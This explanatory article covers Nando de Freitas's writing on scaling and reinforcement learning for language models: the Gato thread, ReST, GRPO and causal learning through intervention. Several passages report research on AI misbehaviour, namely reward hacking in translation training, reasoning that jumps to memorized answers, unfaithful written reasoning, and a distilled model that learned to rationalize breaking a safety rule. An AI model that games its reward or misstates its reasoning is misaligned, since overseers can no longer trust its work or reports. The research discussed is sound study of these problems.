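# Nando de Freitas at Microsoft AI and their writing on reinforcement learning for language models

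## The 2022 scaling claim and the move to Microsoft AI

Nando de Freitas is a machine-learning researcher and a vice president at Microsoft AI, the division behind the Copilot assistant. In May 2022, while at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they wrote on Twitter that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had become a matter of scale. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Since moving to Microsoft in 2024, they have posted about reinforcement learning, cause and effect, and how developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In these later posts, de Freitas emphasizes where a model's experience comes from, but it isn't clear how far that revises the 2022 claim.

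De Freitas has worked with neural networks throughout their career, starting more than thirty years ago as an undergraduate at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. They recalled in a Microsoft AI staff profile, *Nando de Freitas* (2025), that their first project produced diagnostic tools for control valves in the country's mines. A Wikipedia entry, *Nando de Freitas*, lists a Cambridge doctorate in 2000 on Bayesian methods for neural networks. These methods assign probabilities to a range of possible values for each quantity in the network, while ordinary training picks a single best value. De Freitas became a professor at the University of British Columbia in 2001 and taught at Oxford from 2013 to 2017. They joined DeepMind in 2014, when it bought the Oxford spinoff Dark Blue Labs, and later ran its team for generating audio and images.

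### Gato and the thread of 14 May 2022

The thread began as a defence of Gato, a DeepMind system on which de Freitas was one of three senior authors. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, presented it as a single network with one set of weights that could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. They converted all the data, from web pages to the torques in a robot's joints, into sequences of tokens (small numbered units, such as fragments of words). They then trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters to predict the next token whenever it was text or an action. Gato learned actions largely by copying recordings of specialist systems that had been trained on their own tasks by reinforcement learning. It reached over half the specialist's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks, on a scale where random behaviour counts as zero.

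An opinion article in The Next Web, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI* (13 May 2022), criticized Gato and compared it to a games console with 600 titles stored on it. The writer argued that DeepMind and OpenAI had both failed at the first problem on the way to AGI, which is to build a system that can learn new things without training.

De Freitas answered the next day in four posts, which The Next Web reprinted in full. The first contained the lines that made the news: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" De Freitas then wrote that the work was now about making models bigger, safer, more efficient with computing power and faster at sampling (producing output). It was also about smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of input and output, such as text or images), "INNOVATIVE DATA" and "on/offline".

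In the second post, de Freitas wrote that solving "these scaling challenges" is what will deliver AGI. They said this required research, such as S4, a network design for handling very long sequences, but not "philosophy about symbols". That phrase dismissed an old dispute over whether a machine must have symbols and rules built in, as in logic or algebra, before it can reason. De Freitas replied that symbols are tools in the world and that big networks have no trouble creating and manipulating them.

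In the last two posts, de Freitas wrote that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, "is right", without specifying about what, and that Rich Sutton was right too. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued in 2019 that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem. He called this the bitter lesson. De Freitas considered the lesson sweet, and said they had learned it a decade earlier from the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

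Size was one of eight items on the list, and de Freitas called for research in the same statement that declared the game over. Much of the list also seems to describe Gato's limitations. Reed and colleagues had kept the model at around 1.2 billion parameters because it had to control real robots in real time, and it produced each action one token at a time. A larger model would have needed faster sampling or better hardware. Gato could attend to only 1,024 tokens at once, and the team found it useful to give it a longer memory at deployment than it had in training. For most of the control tasks, somebody first had to train a specialist for Gato to imitate, and the team got good results by keeping only episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained return. This makes the method awkward for tasks that have no specialist.

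"On/offline" is the most relevant entry to what de Freitas wrote later, and also the most cryptic. It probably refers to reinforcement learning, in which a system produces its own actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The online kind uses fresh attempts by the system being trained, while the offline kind uses a fixed store of past attempts. Reed and colleagues used the same terms when they wrote that they had trained Gato offline and "in a purely supervised manner" for simplicity, but saw no reason in principle why it could not also learn by offline or online reinforcement learning. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, but the single-game agents that had supplied its data still outperformed it, and the team suggested that more capacity or offline reinforcement learning might close the gap. If this reading is right, de Freitas already included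 reinforcement learning in his list of scaling problems in 2022, but did not claim that it mattered more than the rest.

World models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions, later became important to de Freitas, but the thread did not mention them and Gato was not one. Reed and colleagues trained Gato to choose actions but not to predict the images or sensor readings that would follow, which they left as a possible direction for future work.

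Press coverage simplified the argument. Cuthbertson's (2022) article, *'The Game is Over'*, had a headline describing DeepMind itself as on the verge of human-level AI, and reported that, by de Freitas's account, Gato just needed scaling up. De Freitas had labelled the statement an opinion and given no date for AGI. The article also included more cautious replies from de Freitas. When the machine-learning researcher Alex Dimakis asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation, de Freitas answered "Far still." They also called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face".

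In a newsletter that The Next Web quoted, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but conceded that the name was not entirely fair because de Freitas "knows full well" that making models bigger is not enough. They disagreed about what else was needed. Marcus saw in Gato the same mixture of brilliance and incomprehension as in earlier systems, and concluded that AI researchers would have to learn from how humans reason, understand the physical world and acquire complex concepts. De Freitas saw the remaining problems as ones of efficiency, memory, data and training, which researchers could solve with large networks and without a new theory of thought.

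The Gato results could not settle this. Reed and colleagues hypothesized that scaling up data, computing power and parameters while steadily broadening the range of tasks would yield an agent able to adapt to still more tasks with little extra data. Good scores on hundreds of tasks Gato had trained on give some support to the first half of that hypothesis. They are weak evidence about AGI because they don't measure the ability to learn new things, which was The Next Web's complaint. De Freitas didn't claim that bigger models alone would be enough, which would be easy to test. The list in his thread includes "INNOVATIVE DATA" and ends in an ellipsis, so it could cover almost any later discovery, which makes his broader claim hard to refute.

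### Microsoft AI

Microsoft set up its AI division in March 2024 to work on Copilot and on other consumer AI products and research, as its chief executive, Nadella, told staff in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*. Suleyman became the division's head and Karén Simonyan its chief scientist. Both came from the startup Inflection AI, and Microsoft also hired most of Inflection's staff, according to Bass (2024) in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder*. Nadella wrote that Microsoft would keep building products on top of OpenAI's models, so the division was not a rival to OpenAI at that point.

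The division then recruited heavily from DeepMind, Suleyman's old employer. Dyos (2025), in *Microsoft's AI boss just raided Google*, counted three former DeepMind researchers arriving at a new Zurich office in one week of February 2025, after two hires from DeepMind's health work the previous December. De Freitas had made the same move some months earlier. Wikipedia dates the move to September 2024 and cites two news reports. One of them, Sifted's *Microsoft scoops up talent from AI video startup Haiper* (2025), gives no joining date, so the month seems to rest on the other, a December 2024 article in the Observer. If that is correct, de Freitas had been at Microsoft for between three and eight weeks when they posted a thread on reinforcement learning and causality on 24 October 2024. A single source is weak evidence for the month, but de Freitas appears to have joined before posting the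 thread.

In the profile, dated 29 January 2025, de Freitas is a vice president and a member of the multimodal team. They said the team works on perception, such as working out what an image is about, and generation, such as producing "a fully interactive movie or game". This is harder than generating a video clip because a game has to respond to whatever the player does. Two months later, Sifted reported that the two founders of Haiper, a London startup that made AI video tools, and one of the startup's researchers had joined Microsoft AI and would report to de Freitas.

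It is less certain whether de Freitas's job is still the same in late 2026. Microsoft still had the profile on its site in July 2026, which is mild evidence that nothing has changed, though companies often leave old staff pages up. The division around de Freitas has certainly changed since the job description from January 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft started a team to pursue what it calls "humanist superintelligence" (superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability). According to Fortune (2025), the company chose the phrase to set its effort apart from more purely technological goals.

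The public record of de Freitas's thinking since the move is limited to posts that survive in stored copies, one company profile and a personal blog. The profile covers their career, teachers and team but not reinforcement learning or any other way of training a model, so the posts and blog are the only sources on those subjects. Some of the posted text came from a chatbot and is weaker evidence of de Freitas's views than their own sentences. The posts are personal remarks, usually brief, and don't show how Microsoft trains its own systems.

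### How developers train a language model

Developers usually build a language model in stages. The first is pretraining, and everything after it is called post-training, which mainly means supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In June 2026, de Freitas proposed replacing these stages with one stream of interaction.

In pretraining, developers run a huge body of text through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The method works on such large collections because nobody has to label the text by hand. The trained model continues text plausibly, but it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions, because its training text contained both.

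In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of requests with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers. This works much like pretraining, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, and the model is still imitating. The results depend on the examples. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a later relative of Gato, built by adapting a model for text and images to move robots, play video games and operate software. Supervised fine-tuning produced a capable agent, but the training data lacked diversity and the agent was rarely robust to mistakes.

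Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers, but developers need a reliable way to judge the answers a model writes. Each answer gets a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model acts as the policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible action. For a language model, an action can be a single token or a whole answer. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines reward as a measure of progress toward a task's objective, and notes that a robot's reward might combine success with the time taken, the energy used and safety. For a language model, the reward can be as simple as whether a program passes its tests.

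Many requests have no such test; no program can check whether a letter of condolence is good. For these, developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and say which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, and its scores serve as the reward while the language model trains. This takes far less human work than having a person read every answer. But the reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model that trains against it for long enough can produce answers that score well and that people dislike.

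## Imitation and reinforcement in training a language model

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the probability a model assigns to an answer. They differ in who writes the answer and how much weight it gets in training. De Freitas takes both methods' formulas for granted in posts on reinforcement learning.

### The two objectives

Let x be a request and y an answer, each a string of tokens. The model is the policy, π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y. This probability depends on the model's parameters, θ. Because the model generates one token at a time, log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y, each given x and the tokens before it.

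For supervised fine-tuning on a dataset D of requests and answers, developers look for the parameters that maximize

L(θ) = E[log π(y | x)], where the pair (x, y) comes from D.

Here E means the average over the pairs in the dataset. *More on Large Language Models and RLHF*, a lecture in a McGill University reinforcement learning course, equates this training with imitation learning, in which a machine copies a demonstrator. If the training succeeds completely, the model gives the same answers as the dataset in the same proportions, including any bad ones.

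In reinforcement learning, the model writes y itself, a reward function R gives it the score R(x, y), and developers maximize

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], where x comes from D and y comes from π.

To improve either objective, the training procedure needs its gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the objective fastest. For imitation this is the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the dataset. The gradient of J takes one more step, because θ doesn't appear in the reward at all and only affects which answers the model writes. For a single request, J is the sum of π(y | x) R(x, y) over all possible answers, so its gradient is the sum of R(x, y) ∇π(y | x). By the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇π equals π ∇ log π. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the model's own answers:

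∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)], where y comes from π.

In the policy gradient, the factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the same one supervised fine-tuning would use if y were an example answer in the dataset, so the model imitates its own samples, each weighted by its reward. An answer with a reward of 2 counts as much as two copies of an answer with a reward of 1. An answer with a reward of zero has no effect, and a negative reward makes the answer less likely, which plain imitation never does.

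The source of the answers matters as much as the weights. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) recommended a post by the AI company Thinking Machines and compared reinforcement learning to learning chess without a coach, and supervised fine-tuning to only watching a grandmaster, whose games reach positions that a novice will never see. A model trained purely by imitation has little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the demonstrator didn't make them. A model trained by reinforcement learning practises on the situations it gets itself into, but may learn only at the end of a long answer whether it did well.

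### A question with two possible answers

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer. The network gives each a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the right answer has logit z and the wrong one has logit w, the probability of the right answer is

p = e^z / (e^z + e^w).

Suppose the model assigns probability p = 0.2 to the right answer. Under imitation, somebody supplies that answer and training raises log p. The derivative of log p with respect to the answer's logit, z, is 1 − p, which is 0.8 here.

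Under reinforcement learning, the model guesses an answer and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its expected reward is p. On average, one guess in five is right and produces the same push of 0.8 as imitation. The other four get no reward and produce no push. The expected push is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, a fifth of what imitation gives.

If p is only 0.01, the push is 0.99 under imitation and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 under reinforcement learning, a hundred times weaker. The reinforcement learning push is always p times the imitation push, so at a probability of 0.9 they are almost equal, at 0.09 and 0.1. Imitation pushes hardest when the model is most wrong, which is where the push from reinforcement learning is close to zero.

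Results also vary a lot by chance around these averages. If the model makes eight attempts at the question, at least one will be right about 83% of the time when p is 0.2, but only about 8% of the time when p is 0.01, so the model would learn nothing from most batches in the second case.

This problem is far worse for real answers. An untrained network that chooses evenly among 32,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts, so no realistic amount of computing power would get it a first reward. Developers therefore start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model. Pretraining makes sensible answers fairly likely, and supervised fine-tuning can raise their probability further before reinforcement learning begins.

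Developers have usually divided their computing power accordingly. The lecture notes in RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* repeat a comparison that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made in 2016, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The notes add that reinforcement learning may take a larger share of computing power with agents than this comparison suggests. The two-answer example is compatible with a larger share, since it shows that reinforcement learning needs a good starting point but doesn't limit how much of it is worth doing afterwards.

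### ReST

De Freitas helped develop a method that makes the link between imitation and reinforcement learning unusually clear. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues presented it in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* in August 2023, about a year before de Freitas, the last of the fourteen authors, moved to Microsoft. They tested it on machine translation, which already had good automatic scoring.

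They first trained a translation model to imitate human translations. In what they called the Grow step, this model wrote many new translations of each source sentence (100 in the German-to-English experiment). They scored all of these with a reward model and pooled them with the original human translations.

In the Improve step, the team discarded every translation that scored below a threshold and fine-tuned the model on the rest, usually with the ordinary imitation objective. Then they raised the threshold and fine-tuned again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the successive thresholds could be 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Each round used fewer but better translations, and the team lowered the learning rate each time because language models quickly overfit small datasets. After several Improve steps, the team could use the improved model to generate a new pool of translations in another Grow step.

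ReST replaces the reward in the policy gradient with a weight of 1 for translations that score above the threshold and 0 for the rest. Gulcehre and colleagues pointed out that the update on the model's own translations therefore resembles a policy gradient at the start of training, when the model has barely changed since it generated them. As the model changes, the samples slowly become out of date. The team accepted this because generating translations takes a lot of computing power, and one pool could be reused for several Improve steps.

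Gato's training used a similar filter on episodes from other systems, while in ReST the model generated its own samples. ReST also falls between online and offline learning, which appear as "on/offline" in de Freitas's 2022 list, because the model learns from a fixed set of attempts but periodically generates new ones.

The team tested translation from German to English, Chinese to English, and English to Chinese, the last on an internal Google dataset. The German-to-English results include a comparison with PPO, a method then widely used for RLHF that draws new samples from the model as it changes throughout training.

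| Training method | Average reward (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human translations | 70.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO (online reinforcement learning) | 71.6 |

Adding the model's own translations without filtering them gained one point, and filtering them by reward gained almost six more, so most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra text. The imitation objective also beat the more elaborate offline methods the team tried in the Improve step. Some methods that estimate the value of each next token did worse than plain supervised learning, and the team linked this to the difficulty of choosing among 32,000 tokens.

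The result against PPO is less convincing as evidence against online reinforcement learning. It comes from one dataset, a very small network and a PPO setup borrowed from earlier work. PPO did use more samples than ReST with one Grow step, 24 million against 16 million. Its reward barely rose, and its score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points. ReST's BLEU score did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues took the fall as a possible sign of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

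ReST had the same problem too. Human raters scored every version of it above plain imitation, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. They preferred the output after one Grow step, even though the reward kept rising with a second. The team suspected that the reward model became less reliable as the translations grew less like those it was trained on. It also sometimes gave a translation a higher score when the team repeated the sentence. The rise from 77.8 to 83.1 is therefore weak evidence that the translations got better.

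### What came after ReST

ReST is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers kept its loop and replaced most of its parts. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), published four months after ReST, presented a simpler version for mathematics and programming. The model writes solutions, a program marks each one right or wrong, and developers fine-tune the model on the right ones, then repeat the process a few times. This removes the learned reward model, ReST's weakest part, but only works for problems whose answers a program can verify.

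That paper also justified the loop in a second way, using a statistical method called expectation-maximization. It treats an answer being good as an event whose probability rises with the reward. One step, which corresponds to Grow, estimates which of the model's answers are good. The other, which corresponds to Improve, adjusts the model to make those answers more likely.

By 2025, researchers were again teaching online methods as standard. In the university lecture *"Modern" RL for LMs*, Ivison (2025) covered PPO and the newer GRPO as the basics, followed by several recent refinements. The lecture's subtitle, "Scaling REINFORCE for the LM era", refers to the classic policy-gradient algorithm.

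GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same request and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In the two-answer example with p at 0.2, a right answer then counts as about +0.8 and a wrong one as about −0.2. The expected push is still 0.16, but the wrong answers, which ReST discards, contribute to it. The model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same, as when all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average.

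*ReST-RL* (2025) combined the two lines of work. It uses rewards to select promising beginnings of answers, has the model write new endings for them, and trains the model on those endings with GRPO instead of imitation. Starting partway through a good answer should make success more likely, which is what is needed in the two-answer example. A second stage trains a separate model to estimate how well a partial answer will turn out, and uses those estimates to search among possible answers when the system is in use. On several coding benchmarks, the first stage beat plain GRPO, DAPO (a refinement of GRPO), and a version of ReST that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This supports keeping ReST's filter but not relying on imitation alone.

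On-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines described in October 2025, still relies on imitation, but the model being trained writes the answers itself and a stronger model grades each one throughout. Kellogg compares the stronger model to a chess instructor who rates every move a novice makes. This gives far more feedback than a single reward at the end, but it requires a stronger teacher, so it is better suited to passing on an ability than to discovering one.

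### Whether reinforcement learning is enough

Apart from the October 2024 thread and the June 2026 proposal, no posts are available from de Freitas's time at Microsoft that explain these methods or argue about whether reinforcement learning alone is enough, so attributing a position on that question to them would be a guess. Recent research bears on the question, and much of it concerns what a reward leaves out.

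The policy gradient applies the reward to the whole answer, so if a model reasons badly but writes the right number, training makes both the bad reasoning and the number more likely. *Curing “Miracle Steps” in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions that jump to a correct answer without a sound derivation. These jumps were strongly associated with memorization, as if the model had recalled the answer and written the working around it.

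The remedy was a reward model that reads the whole solution and scores it from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria written for that problem. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the share of problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with answer-only rewards to 62.6% with this reward model. Miracle steps fell by 71%. Both cases used reinforcement learning, so the difference came from what developers chose to reward. However, the remedy again relies on a learned model to judge solutions, which brings back the risk seen in ReST.

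A model's written reasoning may be sound and still differ from the process that produced its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) covers this as part of a wider debate. Pavel Izmailov, an assistant professor at New York University who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, doubted that current training gives models an incentive to write out their reasoning faithfully. "I would say the chances are not very high," they told the magazine, according to NYU's summary of the article. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the formula, which has no term for faithfulness unless someone adds one to R.

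Researchers are starting to measure such side effects directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to find the pressure behind a bad trait and change it, whereas much of the current debate relies on qualitative arguments.

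Developers may not avoid these side effects by returning to imitation, because the examples often come from models already trained with reinforcement learning. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter model that had been trained to favour gambles and sometimes invented justifications for its choices. Koghuashvili then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on this model's reasoning and answers, and the copies also learned to rationalize breaking a rule that required the safe option. This could happen even when the training examples contained no such rule. Koghuashvili found the effect in three small models, using a teacher with a deliberately strong bias, so the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown.

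## Whether acting teaches a model cause and effect

On 24 October 2024, de Freitas posted a thread on the question "Why does RL lead to causal understanding?" The answers are labelled GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so the chatbot wrote them, while de Freitas asked the questions and chose to publish the replies.

GPT-4o gave five reasons why acting can teach a model cause and effect. An agent's actions are interventions, which change the world instead of only observing it. Actions come before their effects, so the order of events is a clue to what causes what. Agents can use counterfactuals, or what would have happened if they had acted differently. Reward ties actions to their outcomes. Some agents also learn a model of their environment that predicts what an action will do. The thread also discussed whether an agent needs a notion of self.

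The idea that actions are interventions has the best support of the five, and de Freitas had worked on it three years earlier. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), a DeepMind report he wrote with 18 others, explains why a model that predicts sequences well can draw false conclusions once it starts to act.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the correct one. A model learns to imitate the expert from recordings, which never show beforehand where the prize is. The model then plays the game itself and opens the left door.

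If the imitator treats this action as evidence, in the way it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize on left | A = left) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The 1 is the probability that the expert opens the left door when the prize is on the left, and the 0 is the same probability when the prize is on the right. Somebody who sees the expert open the left door can therefore be certain that the prize is there. But the imitator picked a door without knowing where the prize was, so its choice carries no information about the prize, and it is wrong to be certain of winning.

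The notation do(left) means that someone set the action from outside. The expert's reasons for going left no longer apply, so the two factors drop out and the probability that the prize is on the left stays at 0.5. The predicted chance of winning is then 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Ortega and colleagues used two boxes, with a frog in the losing one, and called the false certainty a self-delusion. It also occurs with an imperfect expert. If the expert were correct 80% of the time, the imitator would expect to win with probability 0.8, but the true probability would still be 0.5.

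In June 2026, de Freitas applied the same distinction to world models, correcting a formula from P(S′ | A, S) to P(S′ | do(A), S), where S is the current state, A the action and S′ the next state. The original formula gives the probability of S′ when someone is observed taking action A in state S, while the corrected one gives the probability of S′ if an agent were made to take that action.

The two formulas agree when S contains every common cause of the action and the outcome. In the door game, the only common cause is the prize's location, and if S includes it, both give 1 for the correct door and 0 for the other. They can differ when the person in the recording knew something the recording leaves out. A driver may brake for a pedestrian the camera missed, and a model trained on the footage could learn that braking makes pedestrians appear.

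For much of reinforcement learning, the correction only spells out existing practice. Ortega and colleagues pointed out that researchers in the field usually treat an agent's action as a setting that selects which probabilities apply, rather than as a random event to learn from. This gives the same answer as do(A). The correction matters more for world models that learn from recordings of other people.

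### Avoiding the delusion

As a remedy, the report proposes that an agent learn from the results of its actions but not from the actions themselves. At each step, the agent samples a guess about the hidden fact from its current beliefs, acts as the expert would if the guess were true, and updates its beliefs based on what happens next. This procedure is called Thompson sampling.

Ortega and colleagues tried both approaches on a simulated game with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator was given these odds but not which machine was best. When it counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on a bad machine in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it played the same bad machine 19 times out of 20.

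This follows from the numbers in the set-up. The expert picks a machine six times as often when it is the best one, so an imitator that treats its own choices as evidence multiplies the odds that a machine is the best by 6 each time it picks that machine. A loss should divide those odds by 3, so a losing play still doubles them. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, a loss cut the odds to a third, and it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

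Training a network to behave this way requires an expert to be present. The network predicts the expert's action and then takes an action of its own. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training penalizes the network if it gave the expert's action a low probability. The game continues from the network's action. Ortega and colleagues called this counterfactual teaching.

Recordings alone are not enough to teach a model cause and effect. If the imitator goes left where the recorded expert went right, the recording can't show what would have happened next, and another recording that starts with "left" may come from a game with the prize somewhere else. More data doesn't help, and in 2021 the authors considered this an open problem. They also explained that plain imitation often works anyway because rich observations can reveal the hidden fact, such as the prize's location.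 That may have helped Gato, which learned from recordings a few months later, since an Atari screen shows which game is being played.

The same confusion can arise in chatbots because their input includes their own earlier words as well as the user's. The report opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps bringing up cheeseburgers after a customer says the menu is tacos. If the assistant treats its own first sentence as evidence about the menu, it may repeat the mistake.

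To follow the remedy, an agent must keep track of which parts of a history it produced. Ortega and colleagues compared this to the copy of each movement command that the brain sends to its sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. A chatbot would have to distinguish the tokens it wrote from the tokens the user wrote. The argument therefore requires only a very minimal notion of self, closer to a label on the data than to self-awareness. The label makes learning harder because it increases the number of possible histories. Three binary symbols have 8 possible histories, but 64 if each symbol may be either observed or chosen.

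### Actions as interventions

An agent in reinforcement learning chooses its actions from what it has observed, plus some randomness. If S includes all those observations, no hidden fact can influence both the action and the outcome, so the agent's own experience shows what its actions cause. Imitating a better-informed expert lacks this advantage. But the agent learns only the effects of actions it tries, and the advantage disappears when it learns offline from other people's attempts.

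The advantage doesn't show that a model has to act during training to learn about causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained agents purely by imitation and let them act only when tested. Each episode had five variables connected by a new random set of causal links. The expert in the training data changed each variable in turn to see what it affected. It then received the goal of making one particular variable as large as possible and chose the best intervention.

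In the training data, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. The team then tested the agent on systems where D was the main influence on E. The agent discovered this link through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, five of them relevant, the agent also learned to experiment on only the relevant ones, including in combinations it had never seen.

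This is compatible with the door example, because only the expert at the doors knows something the imitator doesn't. The expert in these experiments learns the causal links from its own interventions, and the imitator can see the results in the recording.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described a game in which one property of the objects (colour, shape or texture) secretly determined the reward, and gave four worked examples in the prompt, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. When the third property determined the reward, Chinchilla could still discover this by experiment, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers argued that text from the internet isn't purely observational, because it includes many descriptions of what people tried and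 what happened.

The causal systems in this study were small, and the range of possible experiments was narrow. The team still expected active training to produce more robust strategies. The results rule out the stronger claim that a model trained only on passive data can't learn how to find causes.

### Order in time

Causes come before effects, but so do many things that aren't causes. A barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. In the door game, the door opens before the prize appears whether the expert or the imitator opens it, so the order of events can't distinguish seeing from doing. Text and video also show events in order, so access to that order isn't an advantage specific to reinforcement learning.

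Timing is more useful in combination with action. *Causal learning from interventions and dynamics in continuous time* reports an experiment in which people worked out how devices were wired by intervening on them while they ran. Some devices had feedback loops, and some had unreliable delays between cause and effect. The successful learners intervened in ways that simplified what they saw. This supports the argument from timing only for agents that can decide when to act, and it is evidence about people rather than models.

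### Counterfactuals

An agent normally sees the result of only the action it took. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. In one population, the same patients would recover on either drug. In another, every patient would recover on exactly one of the two. An agent that gives each patient one drug and records the results will see a 50% cure rate for both drugs in either population. It can't learn from any number of such trials which population it is treating, so it can't learn whether a patient who recovered on one drug would also have recovered on the other.

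Nayebi (2026) proved a general version of this in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Even an agent that knows exactly how likely each outcome is after each action can't, in general, answer questions about what would have happened if it had acted differently. It would also need to know how chance jointly affects the outcomes of different actions. The exception is an environment without chance, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

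Some language model training falls under that exception. GRPO compares several answers to the same request, and a program that checks them will normally give the same answer the same score every time. Training therefore does use the scores that other answers would have received. But these scores show how a checker responds to text, which is a small part of what people mean by causal understanding.

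### Reward

A reward measures how well an attempt went without explaining why. In the previous section, models rewarded for correct answers still reasoned badly. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding only the outcome also didn't ensure that a model's written reasoning affected its answer. Supervised training on a small set of good reasoning examples beforehand helped substantially, and so did adding the missing qualities to the reward. The paper studied causes inside the model rather than in the world, but its results show that a reward can't be relied on to teach what it doesn't measure.

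Ortega, one of the delusions report's main authors, has since argued that learning cause and effect doesn't require reward. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) keeps the rule that actions are "interventions, not evidence" and treats reward as one kind of observation among many, alongside demonstrations and language. It describes an idealized agent that considers every computable explanation of its interactions and sometimes observes the action it should have taken. Ortega proved that such an agent makes only finitely many large errors in imitating any computable behaviour. The result is theoretical, because no real system can consider every computable explanation. But it suggests that the causal benefit de Freitas asked about comes from interacting with the world while correctly treating one's own actions as interventions, and that reinforcement learning is one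 way of getting it.

### Learned models

Many reinforcement learning methods, such as the policy gradient, are model-free, meaning they adjust the policy directly and never train anything to predict the environment. The argument from learned models therefore seems to apply only to some agents, but a theorem extends it to more.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model implicit in its policy. They recovered the model by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as getting a certain result at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of k at which it switches reveals how probable the result is. If the true probability is P, the agent handles goals of up to n steps, and its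 failure rate relative to the best possible agent is at most δ, then the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and no failures, that is 0.1. Raising the failure rate δ to 0.5 increases it only to about 0.14, so being competent at long-range goals matters more than never failing. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the team recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

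The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act optimally without its policy containing any information about how the environment works. This probably describes much of language-model training, where the model writes one answer, receives a score and stops. An agent that uses software over many steps is closer to the kind the theorem covers.

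Nayebi extended the result to agents that do well on average instead of on every goal, and to agents that can't see the full state, which need something like a memory of their beliefs. The recovered model describes interventions, P(S′ | do(A), S), provided that the agent's choices act as interventions. The theorem assumes that they do, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

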